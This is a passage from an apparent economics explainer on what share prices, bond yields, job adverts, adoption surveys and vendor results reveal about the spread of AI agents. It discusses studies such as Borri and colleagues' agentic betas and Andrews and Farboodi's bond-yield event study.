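The betas are recalculated every month and rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across firms. Consumer durables had the highest average beta of any industry, and health care had the lowest. In a week when agent use grew one standard deviation faster than usual, health care shares returned about 0.5% less than the market model predicted.

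Firms with a beta one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their annual or quarterly reports over the next six months, an increase of about a quarter over the 5.5% average. Their managers were also more likely to bring up agents in earnings calls, but only by about 7% of the average. The betas therefore contain some information about which firms are involved with agents, though not very much.

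### Firms with high agentic betas advertised fewer jobs

The job data come from Lightcast, which collects adverts from company websites and job boards and removes duplicates. Borri and colleagues matched the adverts to 1,784 listed American companies and their subsidiaries, which posted 34.8 million adverts between January 2022 and July 2026. They then compared each firm's average monthly number of adverts over the next three, six or nine months with its average over the previous three months.

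The table shows how much lower advert growth was at a firm whose agentic beta was one standard deviation higher than that of similar firms in the same industry.

| Test | Three months | Six months | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months | −0.87% (not significant) | −2.11% | −3.20% |
| All months, allowing for AI beta | −1.28% (10% level only) | −2.47% | −2.96% |
| After Claude Code 2.0 | −3.38% (10% level only) | −4.73% | −4.33% |
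| After Claude Code 2.0, allowing for AI beta | −2.37% (not significant) | −4.15% | −3.88% |

The first two rows use betas from every month. A firm's shares might rise because it is already planning to recruit less, and these betas could pick this up. The last two rows reduce this problem by using only the betas of 26 September 2025, three days before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which could work for longer without help and let users delegate and monitor long tasks. Investors' reaction to the release could not affect these betas.

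For a firm with an average number of adverts, the 4.15% gap amounts to 82 fewer adverts over six months, out of about 2,006. Borri and colleagues found no significant gap in any month from January 2024 until the release. After the release, firms with higher betas advertised less in every month to June 2026.

Once the regression includes agentic beta, AI beta adds nothing to the prediction of job adverts, but it does predict investment. Firms with an AI beta one standard deviation higher increased their capital spending by about 9% more, while agentic beta did not significantly predict capital spending. So the two measures are correlated but seem to pick out different firms.

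### Which jobs the firms stopped advertising

The fall was almost entirely in jobs below senior level. Over the six months after the release, a one-standard-deviation higher beta was associated with 4.5% lower growth in adverts for non-senior jobs and 0.4% lower growth for senior jobs, which is indistinguishable from zero. Jobs asking for at least six years' experience showed no fall either. Adverts fell by 5.0% for explicitly junior jobs and 3.7% for all other jobs, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that experience protects workers, but not that beginners do worse than everyone else.

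Adverts that expected the worker to use AI tools did not fall significantly, but they made up only 2.3% of the total.

Advertised pay did not fall. After six months, it was 0.6% higher at firms with a beta one standard deviation higher, but the difference is not statistically significant. Average pay also depends on the mix of jobs, however. If a firm advertises 90 junior jobs at $60,000 and 10 senior jobs at $150,000, the average is $69,000. Cutting the junior adverts by 5% raises that average by about 0.6%, even if the pay for each job stays the same. Pay for individual jobs could therefore have fallen slightly without lowering the average.

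#### Task scores predict little

Borri and colleagues also tested three scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI. One, by Eloundou and colleagues, counts the tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time. The others are an older score by the economist Michael Webb and one from Anthropic based partly on what people use Claude for. None of the three significantly predicted a firm's job adverts after the release. Agentic beta still did when the regression included these scores. Across all months, Anthropic's score did predict 2.6% lower growth over nine months.

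This seems to favour share prices over expert ratings, but it also raises a doubt about what share prices measure. If agents were taking over particular tasks, adverts should have fallen most for jobs made up of those tasks. An agent that works through software can update a customer's records but can't drive a lorry, for example, so adverts should have fallen more for office jobs than for transport jobs. Instead, adverts at high-beta firms fell by about as much for occupations with low scores as for those with high scores, with estimated falls of 2.8% in production, transport and warehouse jobs and 2.7% in sales and office jobs.

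So the firms may have become more cautious about recruiting. A manager who doesn't know how many staff the firm will need in two years might freeze hiring everywhere, starting with junior jobs. Uncertainty about agents could cause such a freeze before agents replace anybody, but so could an ordinary slowdown.

#### Open-weight models

The result also depends on which models' use the betas are based on. When Borri and colleagues calculated betas from agent use of closed models only, a beta one standard deviation higher predicted 4.7% fewer adverts after six months. With open-weight models, the estimate was +0.2%, indistinguishable from zero.

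An agent should save a firm the same work whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Open-weight models produced only 9% of agentic tokens in the weeks used for the September betas, so their growth may have been a poor guide to agent use in general. But their growth also predicted nothing significant in the test that uses all months, where they produced 65%. Investors may pay more attention to the closed models from leading American developers, or the companies in the sample may mostly use those.

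The correlation between weekly growth in agent use of the two kinds of model was only 0.04, so a firm's beta may depend heavily on whose AI use the researchers count.

### Adopters' gains may say more than vendors' losses

Firms whose shares rose with agent use later advertised fewer jobs. Labour saving explains this pattern better than a threat to sales, because investors would pay more for a firm that can do the same work with fewer staff, while a threat to sales should make its shares fall as agent use grows. Eisfeldt and colleagues found a similar pattern after ChatGPT's release, when firms whose staff were more exposed to generative AI gained value and then advertised fewer exposed jobs.

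Forecasters may therefore learn most from price moves that made fewer headlines. The fall in Thomson Reuters' shares in February 2026 showed that investors were worried about its customers. If the shares of a retailer or a hospital chain rise whenever agent use jumps, investors may expect it to need fewer workers, which is closer to what most people trying to interpret the February falls wanted to know.

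This fits poorly with technology and telecoms, where agentic beta had almost no relationship with job adverts. Two effects could be cancelling out. Firms that use agents well may have high betas and recruit less because they need fewer staff, while vendors that are losing customers may have low betas and recruit less because they are short of money. Borri and colleagues' data can't separate the two, because each firm has only one beta, which covers both its products and its staff.

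A beta can also miss a steady decline completely. Suppose agent use grows 10% every week and a vendor's shares lose 1% a week as a result. Because the growth rate never changes, the regression can't measure how returns vary with it, and the loss shows up in the intercept, a, instead of β.

Shares can collapse over a few months and still have a positive AI beta, and this may have happened to software vendors in early 2026. In their AI beta study, Borri and colleagues tracked about 140 listed software-as-a-service firms. In the last quarter of the data, when software shares sold off, these firms' shares returned almost 1% more than the market model predicted in weeks when AI use grew one standard deviation faster than usual. The estimate is fragile because one quarter has only about 13 weeks.

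### How much weight can the result bear?

The effect is small compared with everything else that determines recruitment. On its own, agentic beta explains about 1% of the differences between firms in how their job adverts changed over the six months after the release.

Most of the gap is also between the firms with the lowest betas and everyone else, as we can see by sorting the firms into four equal groups:

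| Agentic beta before the release | Change in adverts after six months | After nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +1.4% | +7.1% |
| Second quarter | −4.5% | −0.5% |
| Third quarter | −5.1% | −1.6% |
| Highest quarter | −6.3% | −1.3% |

After nine months, the three upper groups were almost the same. The firms that stood out were those whose shares did worst when agent use grew, because they were advertising more jobs. They might have been expanding for reasons unrelated to AI. If agents were saving labour at the firms with the highest betas, we would expect those firms to stand out instead. These averages don't allow for industry or size, but the regressions fit a straight line through all the firms, so they can hide this pattern.

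#### Noisy betas

A beta estimated from 26 weeks of returns is imprecise for a typical firm, although the average over a large group of firms is more reliable. Suppose the part of a share's weekly return that the market doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 5%. The standard error of the estimated response to a one-standard-deviation jump in agent use is then about 5%/√26, or 1%. That is twice the size of the average response for health care, the industry with the most negative beta.

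The agentic factor is noisy too. Its standard deviation is about 36% a week, compared with average growth of about 10% a week in the year to September 2026. OpenRouter carries only about 2% of global tokens, so some of these swings could come from a few large customers starting or stopping a project, which would give investors no reason to react.

Random noise of this kind usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the true effect could be larger than 4.7%. Other news in the same 26 weeks is a more serious problem because it could affect both the betas and later recruitment.

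Tariffs could also explain the gap in job adverts. The September betas use share prices from about 31 March to 26 September 2025. Agent use jumped in April and May and fell in June. Tariffs were moving share prices that spring too, as the United States announced large ones on 2 April and suspended many of them a week later. The regression removes movements in the overall market, but not the extra movements of firms that depend on imports. If those firms' shares recovered while agent use was jumping, they would have high agentic betas, and tariffs might later have reduced their recruitment. The effect would have taken about half a year to appear in job adverts, since the gap did not open until October.

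#### One winter

The event study has a single release date, so anything else that began in autumn 2025 could explain its result. The American government shut down from 1 October, two days after the release, until 12 November, which may have delayed recruitment at firms that depend on government contracts. But the gap in adverts was largest in January and February, after the shutdown had ended, and was still about 5.4% in June.

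The tests that use betas from all months don't provide much independent evidence either. The nine-month test has 6,920 observations from about 1,730 firms, which implies four starting months. Since the job data end in July 2026, these are probably July to October 2025, so all the tests cover largely the same winter.

However, the lack of any significant gap in the 21 months before the release is fairly strong evidence that the method doesn't tend to find gaps by chance.

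The gap's timing also weakens a common objection to studies of AI and jobs. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job adverts in AI-exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They argue that rising interest rates fit the timing of that fall better than AI does. Interest rates are a less plausible explanation for a gap that appeared only in October 2025, although they could still affect some firms more than others.

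#### Adverts are not jobs

A firm that advertises fewer jobs may still employ as many people, for example because fewer of its staff are leaving. Borri and colleagues cite a study by Hampole and others, which found that AI reduced demand for the tasks exposed to it, but that growth at the firms adopting AI offset much of the effect on employment.

Separate evidence suggests that young people are having trouble finding work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new American graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. It also describes research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment fell among early-career workers in exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service. This result fits Borri and colleagues' finding on experience, but not their finding that job adverts fell across all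 kinds of occupations.

#### Relative effects and overall speed

These regressions only compare firms with one another. If agents had reduced job adverts by 10% at every firm, the estimates would be the same as if agents had changed nothing. So we can't use the 4.73% to estimate how many jobs agents have replaced across the economy.

The monthly gap in job adverts between high-beta and low-beta firms also didn't grow with agent use. It shrank from 7.6% to 5.4% between January and June 2026, while monthly agentic tokens rose 13-fold. A forecast based on the January gap and the growth in tokens would have greatly overestimated the June gap. Firms may adjust their recruitment once, when they see what agents can do, rather than continually as they use more tokens.

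### What share prices imply about software engineers

Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab (2026), in *The macroeconomic effect of AI*, use share prices to estimate how much AI raises the productivity of software engineers. According to Borri and colleagues, Blumenfeld and co-authors infer this gain from how strongly firms' returns move with an index of AI shares.

An example shows how share prices can contain such an estimate. Suppose two firms each make a profit of 20% of revenue, but one spends 20% of its revenue on software engineers and the other spends 5%. If AI makes engineers 25% more productive, each firm can do the same engineering work for 20% less. The first saves 4% of revenue and the second 1%, so their profits rise by 20% and 5%. If investors expect this, the first firm's shares should gain 15 percentage points more than the second's. A researcher who sees a 15-point gap can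 therefore infer that investors expect a 25% productivity gain.

The productivity gain implied by a 15-point gap depends on assumptions about competition and timing. It is 67% if firms keep only half of the savings and pass the rest to customers. If they keep all the savings but these start only after year 5, it is about 34%, using the same growth and discount rates as for the invented vendor.

Another difficulty is that an index of AI shares can fall on good news for users of AI if chipmakers dominate the index. DeepSeek's R1 model made AI cheaper, which should have helped firms that employ engineers, but Nvidia's shares fell 17%.

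#### Measured gains

Researchers have also measured the productivity gain directly. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, traces two widely quoted figures to their sources. The 26% figure comes from a field experiment with several thousand developers at three organisations, and the 55% figure comes from a single two-hour exercise. Both studies tested earlier coding assistants, so they provide little evidence about agents.

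Newer AI tools increase the amount of code much more than older ones. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to a program) by 40% to 180%, depending on the tool's generation. The gain shrank to 50% for projects and 30% for releases, the versions that developers publish.

They explain this by the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two matter equally, output is

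Y = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work done by AI and H is the work done by people, both starting at 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited AI work, it would rise by 26%.

An estimate based on share prices should therefore be closer to the gain in releases than to the gain in commits, because a firm earns nothing from code it hasn't released. The estimate could be higher if investors expect AI to take over more of the human work, such as reviewing and testing code. Extra releases may not bring in much money either. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

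## What do bond yields and the market as a whole add?

Share prices are better for identifying likely winners and losers than for measuring how fast agents are spreading through the whole economy. Interest rates should reflect that speed, because how much people save depends partly on how rich they expect to be.

Someone who expects their income to double within ten years has little reason to save now. If most people expected this, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge more. The rate to watch is the real interest rate, which is what a loan earns after inflation. Economists summarise the link in the Ramsey rule:

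r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, and g is the yearly consumption growth people expect over that period. ρ measures how much they prefer having things sooner, and γ how strongly they want to keep their consumption even over time. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%.

The rule also explains why the stock market as a whole is a poor guide to expected growth. Growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the rate at which investors discount them. When payments grow steadily, the price depends on the gap r − g, which for the whole market is ρ + (γ − 1)g. If γ is 1, faster growth leaves the gap unchanged. If γ is 2, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% widens the gap from 3% to 11%, which lowers share prices by more than 70%.

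### Real rates and transformative AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that real interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. They defined this as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and used economic growth of 30% a year as their benchmark. They also considered AI that wipes out humanity. Expecting this would also raise rates, because people would save less if they thought their savings would become useless. In their example, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year would gain by borrowing at any rate below 100%, because there is only a 50% chance that they will have to repay the loan.

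The real rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In a model built to estimate what it should have been, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, humanity has a 15% chance of dying out, and otherwise growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The table shows how much various beliefs would add to the 30-year real rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
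|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

Low rates were strong evidence that investors did not hold the last two beliefs, but weak evidence about the first two. Even assuming no chance of transformative AI, the model gave a rate of 2.8%, 1.2 points too high. That error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

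In an interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75% by 31 March 2026, its highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought central banks' efforts to fight inflation had probably caused the rise since the pandemic. He still saw no sign that investors expected anything like 30% growth soon, but said 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

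There is fairly good evidence that real rates rise with expected growth, as the rule predicts, but poor evidence on how much. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a later academic draft by the three economists, compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations in up to 89 countries. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, the real rate was 0.2 to 1 point higher, and 0.53 on average. If γ is 0.53, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about 4 points to the real rate, compared with 8 if γ were 1. That rise would still stand out, because real rates in the paper's inflation-linked data had never gone above 5%. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates, so most movements in rates have other causes.

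A bond's maturity also matters. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with artificial general intelligence arriving within 20 years. But a one-year rate depends on expected growth over one year, so it is no evidence about 2043. The 30-year rate, which the paper also cites, is the relevant one.

### Why rates could stay low anyway

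Perhaps few investors expect transformative AI, and those few can't move bond prices. To profit from their belief, they would have to bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Chow and colleagues estimate that a 3-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the price of a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by 60%. But the bet pays only once other investors change their minds, and it could lose money for years before then. The winnings would also be useless if AI suddenly killed everyone, and would hardly matter if it suddenly made everyone rich.

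Chow and colleagues reply that a 3-point error would be worth about $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone, which should attract plenty of well-informed traders. That is persuasive for arrival within ten years, which should push rates far above their current level. If the market overlooked a small chance of arrival in the 2040s, the error would be smaller and traders would have to wait longer to profit from it, so they would have much less reason to correct it.

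Fear of losing work could also lower rates. People who think an agent may take their job save more, just in case. If consumption growth follows a bell curve (strictly, if it is lognormal), uncertainty adds a term to the rule:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V

V is the variance of consumption growth. Suppose γ is 2 and AI raises expected growth by 1 point, which adds 2 points to the real rate. If AI also makes people much less sure of their own incomes, and the standard deviation of their consumption growth rises from 2% to 10%, the change in the last term lowers the real rate by 1.9 points. The real rate then hardly changes, even though people expect faster growth.

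Chow and colleagues accept that unequal gains would dampen the rise in rates, but argue that rich investors have more influence on prices and that 30% growth is impossible unless most people benefit. Agents could still frighten many office workers into saving more long before growth approached 30%.

No one knows γ precisely either, and it may not be constant. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues' draft gives the example of growth that brings new goods, such as medical treatments that don't exist yet. A richer person may then still value an extra dollar as highly as before, and so have just as much reason to save.

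### What happened to yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied yields on US government bonds around AI releases. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until it is repaid, so a lower yield means a higher price. (MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* reports that bond prices fell, which is the wrong way round.)

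The 2025 version covered 15 release dates in 2023–24. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds fell too. But the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently than around random dates.

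Most of the fall in yields began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts often get early access. Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with those around random dates in the same calendar year. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, falls as large as those observed from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For a window of 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%, so the evidence that yields stayed low for six weeks is weaker than the evidence that they fell.

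The longer windows also overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 days total 1,830 days, but the sample has only roughly 800 trading days. The regression can separate overlapping releases only by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up.

Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to judge whether each release was good news about AI progress. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. If the other 13 releases were bad news, yields should have risen around them, but they did not. Those releases still slightly raised forecasters' odds of human-level AI before 2040, so they may have been good news too, but less so than the first group.

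#### Are the effects some years away?

In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi read the falls in bond yields as a sign that investors expected slower consumption growth or saw less risk of an extreme outcome. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that short-term yields had barely changed, which suggested that investors thought AI's effects would "emerge in a few years".

A ten-year yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates expected over ten years, so it could fall by 0.1 points because expected rates are 0.2 points lower in years 6 to 10 and unchanged before that. A two-year yield would then not move. Comparing the two could therefore show roughly when AI's effects will arrive, which few other market signals could do.

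In the later data, from the July 2026 version of the paper, two-year yields also fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, and yields on inflation-linked bonds fell most at the shortest maturities. If investors were reacting to effects on growth, they no longer seemed to expect those effects to be several years away.

#### The falls are too large

In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, if γ is 2, the fall in yields for the average release implies a 0.049-point cut in expected yearly consumption growth. Over 30 releases, this adds up to about 1.5 points, which would be most of normal growth. If investors instead became less worried about extinction (or less hopeful of unlimited abundance), their estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome would have dropped by 2.9 points in total. Investors are unlikely to have ever thought the chance was that high. Either other news pushed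 their beliefs back up between releases, or this interpretation of the fall in yields is flawed.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* gives a reason to doubt that bond yields respond to how fast AI is advancing. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around 24 closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around 23 open-weight ones, so the average over all 47 was close to zero. Both kinds of model use similar technology, and forecasts of general AI moved in much the same way around both, so yields should have moved in the same direction if they were responding to the pace of AI progress. Investors may care more about who will earn money from AI, or release dates may coincide with other news that moves bonds.

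### Falling yields with faster growth

Several economists have proposed ways for good news about AI to lower yields. In a model by Caleb Maresca, AI speeds up growth but moves wealth towards owners of risky assets. Buyers of safe bonds lose out, so they want to save. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his result that the safe rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. With the earlier values of ρ and γ, the Ramsey rule would give 12%.

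An earlier paper by the same economist, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), reached the opposite result. In its model, a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. So even the direction in which rates move depends on who gains from AI and what they can do to prepare.

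Rich households could also lower yields by saving most of what they gain from AI and putting some of it into safe bonds. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests instead that the extra saving comes from workers who fear for their jobs.

The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* instead attributes lower yields to the government's finances. When growth speeds up, tax revenue rises much more than spending, so repayment becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, enough to lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change around the releases in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if this were the main cause.

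The falls are therefore decent evidence that bond investors take AI seriously, and almost none about whether they expect it to speed up growth.

### Buying AI shares as insurance

People who fear for their incomes can also buy shares that would rise if AI replaced their work. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models this in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). In his model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves a typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less than before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%.

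Money is worth more to people when they have less of it. With the model's setting of γ = 4, a dollar received after the leap is worth 0.75⁻⁴ = 3.16 times as much to the household as a dollar in normal times. Investors will therefore pay about three times the expected value for a payment that arrives only after the leap. If they think the leap is 1% likely, an observer who ignores this effect will infer from the price that they think it is 3% likely.

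If the yearly chance of the leap is 1%, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If it is 0.1%, the multiples are 10.4 and 9.8. Extinction risk narrows the gap, because AI shares are no use as insurance if nobody survives.

The reverse applies to software vendors. If agents ruin a vendor in the same years that they cost its shareholders their jobs, the shares lose their value when shareholders most need the money, so the price will fall by more than the expected loss. The invented vendor's fall from $100 to $80 fitted a 32% chance of losing everything after year 10. If investors gave that outcome 3.16 times its normal weight, a 13% chance would be enough to explain the same fall. The February falls could therefore overstate how much displacement investors expected, even if nobody panicked.

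It is unclear how much of this happens in practice. Chen notes that technology shares have risen faster than the S&P 500, but that could simply reflect higher expected profits. Wealthy people own most shares and depend less on wages, which should weaken the motive. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. According to the preface, one proposition, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as written, but the share price calculations do not depend on it.

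### Yields in late 2026

The 30-year US government bond yield was 5.295% on 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), about 0.6 points higher than a year earlier. It had ranged from 4.632% on 27 February to 5.664% on 5 October. The ten-year yield was 4.979% on 1 December.

These are nominal yields, which include compensation for expected inflation, so they can rise without the increase in growth expectations that a reader of Chow and colleagues might infer. The rise also had more immediate causes. Traders were certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate on 9 December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026) also cites higher oil prices as a reason European yields rose.

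Real interest rates could also rise because optimistic AI companies are borrowing to build data centres, even if ordinary households don't expect to be richer. This borrowing increases the demand for savings, whether or not the data centres ever earn back their cost. Halperin mentioned a bond issue of about $27 billion by Meta, and thought such borrowing was probably already raising interest rates.

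Investors may also want higher yields because the government is borrowing heavily. Official projections cited by The Two Cents show federal debt rising from about 100% of GDP to 172% by 2055. If AI speeds up growth, it could shrink deficits and lower yields, so a rise in yields might mean that investors have become less optimistic about AI.

Even without these complications, a rapid spread of agents might barely show in long yields. If agents saved a tenth of all paid work within five years and the freed workers found equally productive jobs, output would rise by about 6%, because wages are roughly 60% of the economy's income. Averaged over 30 years, that adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which would raise the 30-year real yield by about 0.2 points if γ is 1. The nominal 30-year yield moved by almost that much in the six trading days to 23 November. The ten-year yield would rise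 by about 0.6 points, roughly as much as the 30-year yield rose in a year from all causes.

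## How can a forecaster combine market signals with other indicators?

Share prices and bond yields move for many reasons besides AI agents, so a forecaster also needs evidence of what firms are doing with AI. Most of this evidence arrives more slowly than price data, and every source has its own bias. The last column of the table matters most when combining sources, because an indicator that responds to the same news as share prices adds little new information.

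| Indicator | What it measures | Delay | Main bias | Independent of share prices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official adoption surveys | Share of firms that use AI at all | About three weeks | Light users count as much as heavy ones | Largely, since few of the firms have listed shares |
| Revenue of AI companies | What customers pay for AI | One to three months | Doesn't show what work the AI does | Partly, since investors react to the same figures |
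| Token volumes | How much text AI models process | Days or weeks | Developers and long agent tasks dominate | Largely |
| Software renewals and seat counts | Whether customers keep paying vendors | A month after each quarter, or years for long contracts | Vendors choose what to publish | Hardly, since the reports move the shares |
| Job adverts | Demand for new staff | Months | Adverts are not jobs | Largely, though a fall in its shares may make a firm recruit less |
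| Benchmarks on long tasks | What agents can do | Weeks after a release | Favour tasks that a computer can check | Partly, since one release can raise scores and move shares |
| Studies of output | What people finish with AI's help | Many months | Mostly cover software | Largely |

### Adoption surveys

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that each two-week round goes to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, and that each business answers every twelve weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the results for all American businesses with employees. In the two weeks to 16 November 2025, 17.3% had used AI in some part of the business, and by 4 October 2026 the share was 24.6%.

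Large firms are more likely to use AI. Willison's average of six surveys to early October gives 40.7% for firms with at least 250 staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is more useful for judging effects on work, but it doesn't show how much work AI does. A firm where one person drafts adverts with a chatbot counts the same as an equally large firm that uses agents for its customer service.

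Other measures of adoption give much higher figures:

- 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.
- 55.9% of the businesses in payment records from Ramp, a company-card provider, paid for AI in September 2026, according to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*.
- Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly used AI. Benaich notes that 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

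The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp figure as more than half of "all businesses", but that figure covers only the businesses in Ramp's records. Comparing the 2025 Census figure with the 2026 Ramp figure would make it look as if adoption had tripled in a year.

It is safer to follow one series over time, but changes to the survey can make even a single series hard to compare with its own past. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services. Reported use jumped from about 10% to about 18%, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new wording seems to have made little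 difference overall. The Bureau also draws a new sample every year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

Small dips can also mislead. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of the Census data seemed to show AI use at large firms falling from about 14% to 12%. By February 2026, about 30% of large firms used AI under the survey's broader question, and that share has since risen by about ten points.

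Firms have been good at predicting their own AI adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms in early 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use by the end of June matched this. Firms surveyed last winter expected 22% to be using AI within six months, and surveys from May to July found 20.6–21.8%. A forecaster can therefore use firms' stated plans to estimate adoption six months ahead, and may gain little by also consulting share prices.

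Predicting the effects of adoption is harder. In 2.3% of responses to the Census survey last winter, firms said AI had raised their employment over six months. In 2.0% they said it had cut employment, and in 95.7% they reported no change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that nine in ten of nearly 6,000 executives surveyed in four countries had seen no effect on jobs or productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase.

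### Money, tokens and vendors' accounts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $100 billion by July 2026. Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, because customers have to pay. But this figure combines revenue from chatbot subscriptions and agents, and revenue can understate growth in use when prices fall.

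From November 2025 to September 2026, agentic tokens on OpenRouter rose about 118-fold, while the share of firms using AI in the Census survey rose by about two fifths. Both figures can be accurate, because the survey measures how many firms use AI and tokens mostly measure how much the heaviest users use it. A forecaster who extrapolated from tokens alone would predict that agents will reach ordinary offices much sooner than they will.

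Vendors' financial results show whether customers are leaving the firms whose share prices fell. Salesforce's revenue was $11.6 billion in the three months to 31 October, up 13% from a year earlier (Xinhua, *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income*, 2026). Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce bought in November 2025, contributed $470 million of it, so growth without the purchase was about 8%. Salesforce expects growth of 8–10% next quarter. The purchase will add much less to that rate, because Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the same quarter a year earlier. The drop from 13% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that underlying growth is slowing.

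Few vendors publish how many user seats customers pay for. For Salesforce, the closest thing to a renewal figure is contracted revenue that it hasn't yet earned. 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026) puts this at $65.3 billion, up 10%. The part due within a year was $33.6 billion, up 14%, so the part due later grew by only about 6%. This is roughly the pattern we would see if customers avoided long contracts because they were unsure how agents would change their software needs. But Informatica's contracts also affect the figures, and one quarter is weak evidence.

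Vendors can also change what they report. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, describes how Salesforce stopped giving separate revenue for Agentforce, its agent product, and instead reported that its agents had completed 7.2 billion tasks. Salesforce compared this with 4 billion in the previous quarter, a figure it had recalibrated from 3.2 billion. A forecaster using the original figure would calculate growth of 125% instead of 80%.

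Salesforce's shares fell after the same report because of its weak sales forecast. A forecaster who treats the sales forecast and the fall in shares as separate evidence counts the sales forecast twice.

### Long tasks and finished work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, adds longer and more open-ended tasks.

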